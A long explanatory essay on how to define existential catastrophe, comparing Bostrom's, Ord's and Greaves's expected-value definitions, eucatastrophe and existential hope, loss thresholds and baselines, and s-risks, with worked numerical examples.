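The formula takes one person's probabilities at one time and adjusts them as if the event were certain to happen. Tracking changes in people's beliefs over time instead would get several cases wrong. After extinction, nobody is left whose beliefs could change. In Secret Lock-in, people may remain hopeful forever, and if they do find out about the catastrophe, their beliefs change only then, which is too late. The formula's result depends on how one adjusts the probabilities.

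Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, given what the public knows after the takeover. In 200 of them, the regime is locked in and the future is worth nothing. In the other 800, a revolt will succeed and the future is worth 100 units, so the expected value is 80. Strong evidence of lock-in emerges in 95 of the 200 and, misleadingly, in 5 of the 800.

Conditioning, the usual way of updating on evidence, discards every possibility in which the evidence does not appear. Of the 100 possibilities that remain, 95 are locked in, so the expected value is 5. The discovery has apparently destroyed about 94 per cent of the future's expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe.

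Counterfactual imaging keeps all 1,000 possibilities and changes each to what it would have been if the evidence had come to light. More exactly, it moves the probability of each possibility without the event to possibilities with the event, in proportion to the chance that each of these would have come about. Evidence doesn't cause lock-in, so the 200 locked-in cases stay locked in and the 800 others become cases of misleading evidence. The expected value is still 80, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. If the news also caused the resistance to disband, imaging would include the resulting loss.

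Imaging takes into account only what an event would bring about, so it excludes inferences from an effect to its likely cause. These include the sensible inference that the regime would probably be locked in if such evidence appeared.

Greaves borrows imaging from discussions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if and only if it expected the player to leave the open one. Leaving the thousand is evidence that the million is there, so conditioning favours leaving it. Imaging treats the contents of the closed box as already settled, so it favours taking both. Greaves considers taking both arguably right, but many philosophers disagree, and they may be less troubled by conditioning in general.

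She also admits that calling the discovery a catastrophe might do no practical harm. People can't reduce their chance of finding strong evidence of lock-in without also reducing their chance of being reassured. In the example, the expected value is 5 if the evidence appears and about 88 if it doesn't, and their probability-weighted average is exactly 80. So refusing to investigate doesn't improve the outlook, contrary to the reader's remark about the original definition.

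Even with imaging, the result depends on how people describe the event. Suppose that, on the evidence available before the takeover, a fifth of such regimes would become permanent. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", imaging reduces the expected value from 100 to 80, which is not enough for an existential catastrophe. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over with technology that makes it permanent", the expected value falls to zero. Both descriptions are true of Secret Lock-in, but the takeover counts as the catastrophe only under the second, which nobody outside the regime yet knows to be true.

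### Objective chances and past catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead replied to critics that their definition uses objective probabilities, which do not change just because someone learns something. If the comet was already on course, the chance of a collision was already high before the astronomers knew. When asked where such probabilities come from, one of them suggested something like an average over the opinions of many hypothetical observers, or the opinion of an outsider who is well informed but not perfectly informed. A reader doubted that averaging subjective opinions could produce anything objective.

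Greaves argues that the chances used in this approach can't be those of fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, whatever happens always had a probability of 1, so the expected value of the future would never change and nothing could be a catastrophe. But people also assign chances at a less detailed level. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if its exact motion determines the result, and President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

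On this version, an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of humanity's future falls by a large fraction from the first to the second. In Secret Lock-in, the takeover lowers the chance of recovery to almost nothing, and the discovery leaves it there. This version also covers the 44 setbacks, since one can compare expected value before the first setback with expected value after the last.

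It is hard to say how much detail a description should include. A political scientist who knew only how long past dictatorships had lasted might give the regime a good chance of falling, while an engineer who had inspected its weapons might give it no chance. If both figures are genuine chances at different levels of description, the takeover is a catastrophe at one level but not at the other. Greaves thinks one level might turn out to be the right one, or people might have to specify which level they are using. She leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication.

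Evidential probabilities create a problem for catastrophes that people already know about. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then in 2023 the takeover has a probability of 1. Adjusting the probabilities to make it certain therefore changes nothing, and the formula gives a loss of zero. An obvious solution is to use the probabilities that people had before the takeover. Philosophers of science face a similar puzzle about how a theory can gain support from facts that scientists already knew. Greaves expects that whatever solves that puzzle will also solve this one. The problem matters more for describing history than for setting priorities, since nobody can prevent a takeover that has already happened.

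### Why the loss may have to be permanent

A very large but brief disaster can reduce expected value as much as extinction. In a deliberately unrealistic case from Greaves, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, more than the total expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 life continues as it would have otherwise.

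If the ordinary future is worth 100 units and the torture is worth −100, the sadist reduces the total to zero. The loss equals that from extinction, so the event meets the definition. Yet humanity survives with all its prospects, and someone alive in 2200 could look forward to as good a future as if nothing had happened. In the narrow-escape dictatorship, by contrast, recovery is only a slim possibility.

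Greaves suggests excluding such cases, because the disasters that worry people reduce value across the whole of the future. Her preferred definition therefore requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". In one sense the sadist's damage is permanent too, since the total value of history from the twenty-first century onwards will always be lower. She points to another sense, in which permanence depends on how much of the expected value from each later date onwards the event has removed. For dates after 2200 the sadist has removed none, so the loss is not permanent and the case is excluded, as intended.

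Unless the permanence condition is applied carefully, it will bring back the difficulty that Cotton-Barratt and Ord started with. Suppose the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling does fall after thirty years. If permanence means that the loss must in fact last, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. To count it as one, we have to judge permanence from the time of the takeover. At that time, the expected value of every later period is far lower than it would have been without the takeover, even though some of those periods may turn out well.

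Excluding the sadist has a moral drawback, because someone who worked only on existential risk would ignore the torture even though, on the assumed figures, preventing it is as important as preventing extinction. Greaves presents permanence as a way to focus on realistic cases, not as a claim that brief suffering matters less. One could add further conditions in the same way, such as requiring that the catastrophe result from badly managed technology, but each would make the definition more complicated and less widely applicable.

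### Unlikely futures that carry most of the value

Expected value can depend heavily on outcomes that will probably never happen. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that humanity stays on Earth and achieves 1 unit of value, and a 1 per cent chance that it settles the galaxy and achieves 10,000. The expected value is about 101 units. An event that rules out settlement reduces it to 1, a loss of 99 per cent, even though humanity would very probably have stayed on Earth anyway.

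A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement doubted that this should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom's concept seems designed for situations like this, in which a small chance of spreading through the galaxy accounts for much of what is at stake. That is a fair account of Bostrom's concerns, but the result is still surprising, because people could live through the event and the rest of history without their lives changing in any way.

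Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports probabilities for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. This can happen when very good and very bad outcomes become less likely too slowly as they become more extreme, so that adding up the possibilities gives no definite total. There is then no "large fraction" of expected value to lose, and the definition cannot class even extinction as an existential catastrophe. A theory that could still rank the available options would help people choose between them, but a ranking alone would not show what fraction of the value an event had destroyed.

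Greaves notes that people who reject expected value as a guide to decisions can substitute whatever measure they prefer. Some philosophers do reject it, including Richard Pettigrew, who objects in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* to the longtermist assumption that morality requires people to maximise expected goodness. Changing the measure can change which events count as existential catastrophes. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 200 units and otherwise gets nothing, and an event cuts that chance to 10 per cent. Expected value falls from 100 to 20, a loss of 80 per cent. On a more cautious measure, which squares the chance of success before multiplying, the value falls from 50 to 2, a loss of 96 per cent. If *α* is 90 per cent, the event is an existential catastrophe only on the cautious measure.

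### Newer work still refers to potential

Expected-value definitions have not replaced the older wording. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites Greaves's paper but defines existential risk in Bostrom's terms. It uses expected value to define a much wider category, "grand challenges", which are events around which people's decisions raise or lower the future's expected value by 0.1 per cent or more. An event can therefore qualify while falling far short of an existential catastrophe.

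*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) also refers to outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential. It treats existential catastrophe as a family of distinct endpoints and rejects a single linear scale of damage. A large, healthy population could permanently lose all influence over its future, while a disaster that killed most people might leave the survivors able to rebuild. Separate endpoints show what has gone wrong, which a single figure for lost value does not. But anyone deciding which endpoint to make less likely still needs some way to compare them.

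The older wording may persist for the simpler reason that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is hard to use. Applying their formula literally would require a probability and a value for every way the future could go, and nobody has these. One reader of their announcement thought the definition was correct but had to be translated before anyone could use it, and recommended talking about extinction or lost potential in most cases.

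### Disasters that have not happened yet

Even without precise figures, an expected-value definition covers events whose only effect so far is to make a later disaster more likely. Suppose a government builds a weapon that nobody can dismantle and that has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone within the next century. No one has died yet. Under a potential-based definition, it is unclear whether the weapon has already destroyed humanity's potential or only threatens to. Ord's treatment of carbon emissions that make a later collapse almost certain suggests that it has, but he does not say how close to certain the collapse must be.

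On the expected-value definition, completing the weapon is itself the existential catastrophe if humanity would otherwise have had a long and valuable future. This weakens the distinction between a risk and a catastrophe, since creating a large enough existential risk is an existential catastrophe even if the weapon never goes off.

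## Existential hope and eucatastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a word for a very large rise in expected value, and they took "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien. In *On Fairy Stories*, Tolkien needed an opposite for tragedy, so he joined the Greek prefix *eu-*, meaning "good", to "catastrophe" in its older sense of the turn that ends a play. A eucatastrophe is the "sudden joyous 'turn'" in a fairy tale, when the enchanted sleeper wakes or the dead knights come back to life.

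Tolkien first presented these ideas in a lecture in 1939 and published the essay in 1947. In a guide also called *On Fairy Stories*, the Tolkien scholar Verlyn Flieger explains that the turn has its full effect only if disaster was close and believable. Tolkien also thought of the turn as a kind of grace, "never to be counted on to recur", and called the birth of Christ the eucatastrophe of human history.

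Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event that causes there to be "much more expected value after the event than before". Such an event can happen even if nobody was in danger beforehand. They argue that people should seek eucatastrophes just as they strive to avoid catastrophes. English has no ordinary word for the chance of something good, so they called the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope", to match existential risk.

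### From the origin of life to an escape

The paper's main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. More generally, it counts passing any "great filter" as a eucatastrophe. A great filter, the economist Robin Hanson's term, is a step so unlikely that almost no planet gets past it, which might explain why people see no sign of other civilisations. Suppose one planet in 1,000 passes the filter, and only those that pass have a future of any value, say 100 units. Passing it then raises a planet's expected value from 0.1 to 100.

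Multicellular life and intelligence are eucatastrophes only to the extent that they were not inevitable. If intelligence had been 90 per cent likely once life existed, and the future were worthless without it, its arrival would have raised the future's expected value only from 90 to 100 per cent of the value of a future with intelligence. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a past candidate. Her candidates for the future include the settlement of space, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI.

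A successful revolt in the narrow-escape dictatorship is also a eucatastrophe. Greaves can therefore say both that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to prevent and that it turned out to do far less harm than people expected. The revolt only restores what the takeover removed, so a eucatastrophe need not leave humanity better off than it was originally. Someone could cause any number of eucatastrophes by repeatedly endangering humanity and then rescuing it.

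Greaves also requires the increase to be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. She considers a stricter version, in which the increase must be many times that value, and doesn't choose between the two.

Neither version works if the expected value of humanity's future is undefined, as Wilkinson argues it may be. Anders Sandberg raised this problem in a 2015 blog post and suggested comparing the chances of reaching each level of value before an event with the chances after it. This comparison could show that an event was good, but not that it was good enough to be a eucatastrophe.

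### One development at three probabilities

Greaves uses a simple model to relate eucatastrophes to catastrophes. Let *S* be some very good development, such as the settlement of space, and let *X* again be immediate, painless extinction. The future is much better with *S* than without it, and much better without *S* than after extinction:

*E*(*S*) ≫ *E*(not *S*) ≫ *E*(*X*)

Greaves gives no figures, but suppose these three are worth 100, 10 and 0 units. If *S* has probability *p*, the expected value of the future is 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 90*p*. The table shows how much this changes if *S* becomes certain to happen or certain not to.

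| Chance of *S* | Expected value now | Change if *S* happens | Change if *S* never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 14.5 | +85.5 (590 per cent) | −4.5 (31 per cent) |
| 50 per cent | 55 | +45 (82 per cent) | −45 (82 per cent) |
| 95 per cent | 95.5 | +4.5 (5 per cent) | −85.5 (90 per cent) |

At 50 per cent, both changes are large compared with the existing 55 units. *S* is therefore a eucatastrophe, and its absence is a catastrophe, at least if losing half the expected value is enough to count as one. Making *S* more likely both lowers existential risk and raises existential hope.

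If *S* is 95 per cent likely, people already largely expect it, so its arrival adds little to the expected value. Only its absence would be a large change, removing about 90 per cent of that value. If *S* is 5 per cent likely, its arrival would multiply the expected value almost sevenfold, while its absence is roughly what people already expect.

The stricter the definitions, the less often both labels apply. If a catastrophe must remove more than half of the expected value, the absence of *S* qualifies when the chance of *S* is above one in nine. If a eucatastrophe must at least double the expected value, *S* qualifies only when its chance is at most four in nine, so an even chance is slightly too high. If a catastrophe must remove more than 90 per cent of the expected value, the absence of *S* never qualifies in this example, because humanity keeps 10 units out of at most 100.

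### When the loss is that something never happens

Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that the new concept might be unnecessary under Bostrom's definition. As they read it, that definition compares humanity's future with the best it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. In the example, a future without *S* has only a tenth of the attainable value, even if *S* never had more than a 5 per cent chance and losing that chance reduces expected value by only 31 per cent.

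They reply that people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, it would be odd to call this an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years, and clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe. Greaves makes a similar point about space settlement. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but never founding one would not, so one might call the founding a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. She adds that an event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

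The reply works well for the lifeless planet. If a planet without life is worth nothing, it loses all its expected value when life fails to arise, however small that value was. So unless a catastrophe has to be an event, every barren planet that once had a slight chance of life has suffered a catastrophe.

It works less well elsewhere. A drought is a lack of rain, and people readily call a severe one a catastrophe. A failed monsoon differs from another dry year in the Sahara because people had good reason to expect the monsoon. By the same reasoning, it seems natural to call the absence of *S* a catastrophe when *S* was 95 per cent likely, even if nobody can name the day it failed to happen.

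Some standard examples of existential catastrophe also depend on non-events. If the survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild, most of the lost value comes from the lack of recovery rather than from the war itself. A civilisation that gradually lost interest in technology could lose just as much without a war, and Bostrom would class this as permanent stagnation. Requiring an event would exclude this civilisation but include one that signed a treaty giving up technology, even though their futures might be identical. The reply is an account of how people talk about loss, not a reason to care less about losses that no particular event caused.

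### Preparedness and upside work

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that some people were already working to reduce existential risk by averting specific threats, while others were working to increase existential hope by steering towards a world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever obstacles might come.

Greaves finds the supposed connection between preparation and hope unclear. Preparation can in principle serve either to prevent catastrophes or to bring about eucatastrophes, and if the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them indirectly reduces existential risk. For example, a food reserve for a volcanic winter protects the future that people already hope for but does nothing to create a better one.

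Even a case in which becoming well prepared might itself be a eucatastrophe supports Greaves's view that preparedness has no special connection with hope. Suppose a future without disaster is worth 100 units and one with disaster is worth nothing. If preparation raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 40 to 95 per cent, the expected value would more than double, but only because the risk of catastrophe had fallen.

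It is also unclear whether the new terms allow for more work on the upside or only rename that work. The value of an action does not depend on its label. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of *S* is worth 0.9 units, whether that chance starts at 5, 50 or 95 per cent. A funder who could compare expected values directly would not need the terms "existential risk" and "existential hope".

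Funders often work from lists of risks, which can leave out important opportunities. If *S* has a 5 per cent chance, its absence would not appear on a list of existential catastrophes, even though achieving *S* would add 85.5 units. The term "existential hope" gives people a reason to look for such unlikely developments, but only if they measure losses against the expected future. If they measure against the best attainable future, a future without *S* is already on the list, and the new term only changes the emphasis.

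Smaller permanent improvements fit neither term. A reform might have an even chance of raising the future's value from 80 units to 100. The expected value is then 90, and success or failure would change it by only 10 units, about 11 per cent. The reform is an important trajectory change in Beckstead's sense, but its success would not be a eucatastrophe, nor its failure an existential catastrophe. The concept of existential hope is therefore of little use to people who want to make a good future somewhat better.

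Even for large improvements, Greaves leaves open whether people could do much to bring about any plausible eucatastrophe. The historical examples are little help, since one of them, the origin of life, happened long before there were people.

### From a chance to a belief

The term spread mainly through the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to support emerging technologies. In 2018 the institute's Allison Duettmann launched ExistentialHope.com, which is named after the 2015 paper and collects reading lists. Moore (2018) quotes Duettmann's call for "intelligent optimism" in place of fatalism. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their terms, a reader warned that "existential hope" sounded like the opposite of existential despair. One of the site's pages, "Existential Angst & Existential Hope", used the term in that sense, listing Nietzsche and Sartre alongside works meant to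 counter feelings of meaninglessness.

"Eucatastrophe" was harder to popularise. In the newsletter *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, the Foresight Institute complained that many people hear only an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe", and offered 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a better word. The newsletter also invited stories about the first dog to return to active life after being frozen, an event that Foresight's co-founder Christine Peterson had suggested would inspire existential hope. Such a revival would be encouraging but probably not a eucatastrophe in the 2015 sense, since much of the good news would only be evidence of what was already possible.

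By 2026, the programme's definition had changed. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?* calls existential hope "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. A belief is different from a chance, since people could become more hopeful while the chance of a eucatastrophe fell, or not notice when it rose.

The two might still be connected, because people who believe in a good future may work harder for it. Sandberg distinguishes hope, which is for a particular outcome, from optimism, a general expectation that things will go well. He cites research in which hope predicted law students' achievement and optimism did not. This is weak evidence about civilisation as a whole, because the students knew what they were aiming for and roughly how to get there, while people disagree about what a flourishing future would be.

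Much of the Foresight Institute's recent work tries to make such futures easier to imagine. In August 2025 it launched AI Pathways, two detailed scenarios written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, with Cotton-Barratt among the contributors. One describes a decentralised, democratic world that prioritises defensive technologies. The other describes "Tool AI", powerful systems with little ability to act on their own. Foresight presents Tool AI as a way to gain major benefits without the risks of artificial general intelligence, so promoting it could both raise existential hope and lower existential risk, as in Greaves's middle case. One of the organisers later said that people seemed to favour it mostly as an interim stage, with the option of developing more general systems when society was better prepared.

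In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's page *Foresight Institute* listed a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the programme. That year the programme ran a contest with $10,000 in prizes for descriptions of a world in which AI has gone right. According to Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, the judges looked for imagination, coherence, hopefulness and ambition grounded in reality. Entrants had to describe a plausible path from the present, but the criteria did not cover how likely that path was or how much better the future might have been.

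SJ Beard uses the term differently again. A talk announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes Beard's existential hope as the possibility that humanity is the first species on Earth able both to contemplate its own annihilation and to shape its future to avoid it. Beard hopes for success in preventing extinction, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had classed as reducing existential risk.

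## How much must be lost for a bad future to count

A definition of existential catastrophe that goes beyond extinction needs a standard for how much a surviving civilisation must lose. Bostrom requires a "drastic" loss of potential, or a future that is "dismally" flawed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord require the loss of "a large fraction" of expected value. None of these phrases specifies a number. The definitions also differ in what they compare the bad future with, and that choice can matter more than the number.

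### Where to put the threshold

Greaves considers both 90 per cent and 50 per cent reasonable thresholds, though they are far apart. Suppose extinction is worth nothing and the future without some disaster would be worth 100 units. With a 90 per cent threshold, the disaster is existential only if it leaves fewer than 10 units. With a 50 per cent threshold, it is existential if it leaves fewer than 50. Greaves calls the exact figure "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and considers that desirable, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

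The lower figure fits poorly with some of her own wording. She introduces the broad concept as covering any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, but an event that destroys half the future's value is only half as bad as extinction. Ord's explanation in *The Precipice* is similarly ambiguous. He says that the "greater part" of humanity's potential must be gone, which suggests anything over half, but also that "very little" must remain, which suggests something nearer 90 per cent.

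Discussion on the EA Forum has favoured stricter thresholds. *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes a "drastic" loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction would. One commenter counted a lock-in as an existential catastrophe if it left the world less than 10 per cent as good as it would have been without any lock-in.

Michael Aird's Convergence Analysis amendment, which requires the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, seems to rule out a threshold of 50 per cent. Aird warns that the smaller losses in the category of non-existential trajectory changes may still be important. The warning is necessary because, with a threshold of 90 per cent, the category includes both an event that permanently destroys 85 per cent of the future's value and one that destroys 1 per cent, even though the first is much more like extinction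 than like the second.

One way to make a threshold concrete is to compare a damaged future with a gamble. If people value gambles by their expected value, a future worth 10 units is as good as a 10 per cent chance of 100 units and a 90 per cent chance of painless extinction. With a threshold of 90 per cent of value lost, a damaged future counts as an existential catastrophe if that gamble would be better. The test is imperfect, because many people would refuse to gamble with everyone's life even if they thought the damaged future was nearly worthless.

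### Choosing a baseline

Suppose humanity settles a few nearby planets, permanently gives up going any further, and lives well there for as long as it can. Suppose also that this future is worth 30 per cent of the best one humanity could have had. The loss is 70 per cent if we measure it against that best future, but a different baseline would give a different figure.

Bostrom's account of flawed realisation compares a future with the best that was otherwise achievable, so the settlers have lost 70 per cent. Under definitions based on expected value, the loss depends on how well people expected things to go. A third possible baseline is the status quo, in the sense of today's living conditions continuing indefinitely. If the best future is worth 100 units and today's conditions would be worth 5, the results are as follows:

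| Baseline | Value of baseline | Result of getting 30 units | Catastrophe at 50 per cent? | Catastrophe at 90 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable future | 100 | 70 per cent loss | Yes | No |
| Expected future, if prospects were good | 80 | 62.5 per cent loss | Yes | No |
| Expected future, if prospects were mixed | 40 | 25 per cent loss | No | No |
| Today's conditions continued | 5 | Sixfold gain | No | No |

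People usually call something a catastrophe when it makes life much worse than it was, so the status quo is probably the baseline closest to ordinary usage. Ord rejects this baseline when he says that locking in the current state of civilisation could be an existential catastrophe. Greaves describes existential catastrophes as "enormously worse than the status quo", but her formula shows that by "status quo" she means humanity's current prospects, not its current living conditions.

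If losses are measured against the future's expected value, two people can agree about everything that happens on the settled planets and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. An optimist who thought humanity would probably reach the stars would see a terrible loss, while a pessimist who thought it would probably destroy itself would see a better outcome than they expected.

Using the best attainable future avoids this disagreement, but people then have to say when it was attainable. The sensible choice is just before the event being judged. Suppose an earlier war had already reduced the best attainable future from 100 units to 40, and the settlers then achieve 30, or 75 per cent of what was still possible. Their decision to stop loses at most 10 units, while the war removed 60. Measuring from before the war would make their decision look like an existential catastrophe, even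 though the war caused most of the loss.

The choice of baseline does not settle the threshold either. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (Aird, 2020) uses the term "failed continuation" for an existential catastrophe in which humanity survives. A reader asked why locking in vast nonhuman suffering would be an example. Aird replied that destroying humanity's potential essentially means preventing humanity from ever achieving something close to the best possible future. The settlers' 30 per cent is not close to the best, so by this standard they have suffered an existential catastrophe. But nearly a third of their potential remains, so it is hard to say that they have lost "the vast majority" of it.

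### When ordinary survival counts as a catastrophe

If the best attainable future is far better than anything people are likely to achieve, a future could seem wonderful and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible. Some moral views imply instead that a near-best future is fairly easy to reach, so that a civilisation mainly has to survive and avoid obvious disasters. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls these "easy eutopia" views. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against them in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series.

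*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Hardly anyone today would call this a catastrophe. But the paper estimates that humanity could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If each could support a hundred billion equally happy people for equally long, and value is the total of everyone's happiness, common-sense utopia achieves one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of the value of the best attainable future.

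That result may seem a good reason to reject adding up happiness in this way. The paper appeals to the intuition that people should not give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction, however good that future would be. Under expected value, this strong intuition implies only that common-sense utopia is worth at least a thousandth of the best future, which could still mean a loss of 99.9 per cent. To show that common-sense utopia isn't an existential catastrophe when the threshold is a 90 per cent loss, one would have to reject even a 10 per cent chance of the best future with a 90 per cent risk of extinction.

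Such a gap could also exist between civilisations of the same size, because the best ways of using matter and energy might produce far more value than nearly all the other likely ways. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this the "extremity of the best" and takes no position on whether it holds. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* was more pessimistic, thinking there were so many ways to lower the future's value that getting even a few things wrong might leave it close to zero. For example, if a civilisation's value is the product of six features and it gets each of them 60 per cent right, it achieves less than 5 per cent of the best possible value.

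Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future worth 100 units, and an 85 per cent chance of ordinary survival worth 5 units. If losing at least 90 per cent of the best future's value counts as an existential catastrophe, the probability of one is 95 per cent, and ordinary survival accounts for 85 of those 95 percentage points. "Reducing existential risk" would then consist largely of making surviving civilisations better, which many longtermists call trajectory change and treat as the alternative to reducing existential risk.

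The expected value of this future is 0.05 × 100 + 0.85 × 5, or 9.25 units. Settling permanently into ordinary survival loses about 46 per cent of that, so it isn't an existential catastrophe even with a threshold of 50 per cent. But a small change in the probabilities reverses this result. If a near-best future had a 10 per cent chance and ordinary survival an 80 per cent chance, the expected value would be 14 units and ordinary survival would lose 64 per cent of it.

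On either baseline, an ordinary civilisation has suffered a catastrophe only if it can no longer do much better. If near-best futures are hard to reach, the main worry may be an undramatic event, such as the adoption of a constitution that permanently fixes decent but mediocre values.

### Futures full of suffering

Some futures in which humanity survives could be worse than extinction. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, Max Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks. He extended Bostrom's ranking of risks by scope and severity. Extinction would remove everything valuable from humanity's future. An s-risk could affect sentient life throughout the universe, and would add something terrible as well as removing what was good. Daniel illustrated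 the difference in severity by comparing a fatal car crash with a lifetime of inescapable torture for a single person.

A future of mass suffering could be a greater loss than extinction, and would then easily meet any of the thresholds. But Daniel's text allows that some s-risks might not be existential risks. For example, a quarter of the universe might be full of suffering and the rest full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might consider humanity's potential fulfilled, despite the astronomical suffering.

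Suppose instead that an entirely happy universe, worth 100 units, was attainable. If suffering and happiness count equally, the mixed universe is worth 75 − 25, or 50 units, and has lost half of the possible value. If suffering counts three times as much, the mixed universe is worth 75 − 75, or nothing, which is as bad as extinction. If suffering counts more than that, the mixed universe is worse than extinction. People who agree about what the universe contains can therefore disagree about whether it is a moderate disappointment or one of the worst possible outcomes.

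Aird concludes that s-risks and existential risks overlap and that neither category contains the other. A permanent regime that kept billions of people in conditions like slavery would belong to both. A contented society that filled other planets with suffering wild animals and never recognised the problem might also belong to both. A mostly happy universe with a great deal of suffering in one region might involve only an s-risk. A peaceful farming society that never develops further might be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering.

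If an existential catastrophe requires a large loss of overall value, Aird's view is more accurate than the claim that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, notes that many s-risks fit Bostrom's original definition but that it is often useful to separate them from risks that would prevent future populations from existing. One practical reason, which Daniel pointed out, is that building disaster shelters may make extinction less likely but does roughly nothing to improve the future if humanity survives anyway.

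The definition of an s-risk has also had a baseline problem. Daniel's original version compared future suffering with all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. Lukas Gloor, formerly of the Center on Long-Term Risk, explained in a comment on Aird's post why the group later changed it. A galaxy-wide utopia whose people had occasional headaches could contain more total suffering than Earth ever has. Calling this an s-risk might suggest that people should prevent the utopia, which was never the intention, and might make s-risks in general seem unimportant.

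The newer definition requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. This excludes the headaches if people expect much worse, but it has the same drawback as measuring other losses against expectations. The worse people expect the future to be, the more suffering an event must cause to count as an s-risk.

People who give suffering special weight may also disagree with others about which events are existential catastrophes. Aird notes that, on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of almost completely eradicating suffering might count as one. Extinction might not be a loss at all on such a view, because it would end human suffering. Greaves mentions that some people think humans harm other animals so much that early human extinction would increase total wellbeing, even if happiness matters as much as suffering.

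Greaves suggests that such people could accept the intrinsic value of human lives alone as the benchmark for her formula. A permanent dictatorship could then still count as a catastrophe because of what it does to people. This keeps the term usable, but someone who accepts the benchmark may have to agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe while hoping that it happens.

Greaves thinks people with different moral views will disagree whichever definition they choose. They may agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events are, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Neither kind of definition seems clearly better to her for discussion. The first is more convenient for estimating an event's probability, since the estimate doesn't depend on a moral theory, while the second is more convenient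 for deciding what to prevent.

### Five futures under four definitions

The table applies four definitions to five futures. In these illustrative figures, extinction is worth nothing, the best attainable future is worth 100 units, and the expected value of the future beforehand is 40. The Ord column uses Aird's amendment and measures potential by the best attainable future. The Greaves column uses her expected-value formula.

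| Future | Value | Extinction only | Bostrom (2013) | Ord, with "the vast majority" | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes (100 per cent lost) | Yes (100 per cent lost) |
| Survivors of a war farm at subsistence level and never rebuild | 1 | No | Yes | Yes (99 per cent lost) | Yes (97.5 per cent lost) |
| A harsh dictatorship rules permanently | 2 | No | Yes | Yes (98 per cent lost) | Yes (95 per cent lost) |
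| People live comfortably on Earth but technology stops advancing for good | 10 | No | Yes | Yes (90 per cent lost) | Only with the lower threshold (75 per cent lost) |
| A bad law makes every possible future 5 per cent worse | 38 expected, 95 at best | No | No | No (5 per cent lost) | No (5 per cent lost) |

The law in the last row would not count under any of the table's definitions, even though it could do as much damage as cutting 50 million years from a billion-year future.

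The comfortable plateau is the hardest case. Bostrom's definition counts it whatever it is worth, because technology never matures. Under the other two broad definitions, the answer depends on its estimated value. Suppose the quality of people's lives matters much more than their number, so the plateau is worth 70 units instead of 10. It then loses only 30 per cent of the best attainable value, so it is no longer a catastrophe under Ord's definition as amended. It is also worth more than the 40 units people expected.

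### When a vague line causes trouble

Many useful terms have no exact boundary. In a passage Aird quotes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Milan Ćirković count a disaster with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000. They leave the cases in between vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. People can plan for pandemics without deciding whether 400,000 deaths would count as a global catastrophe.

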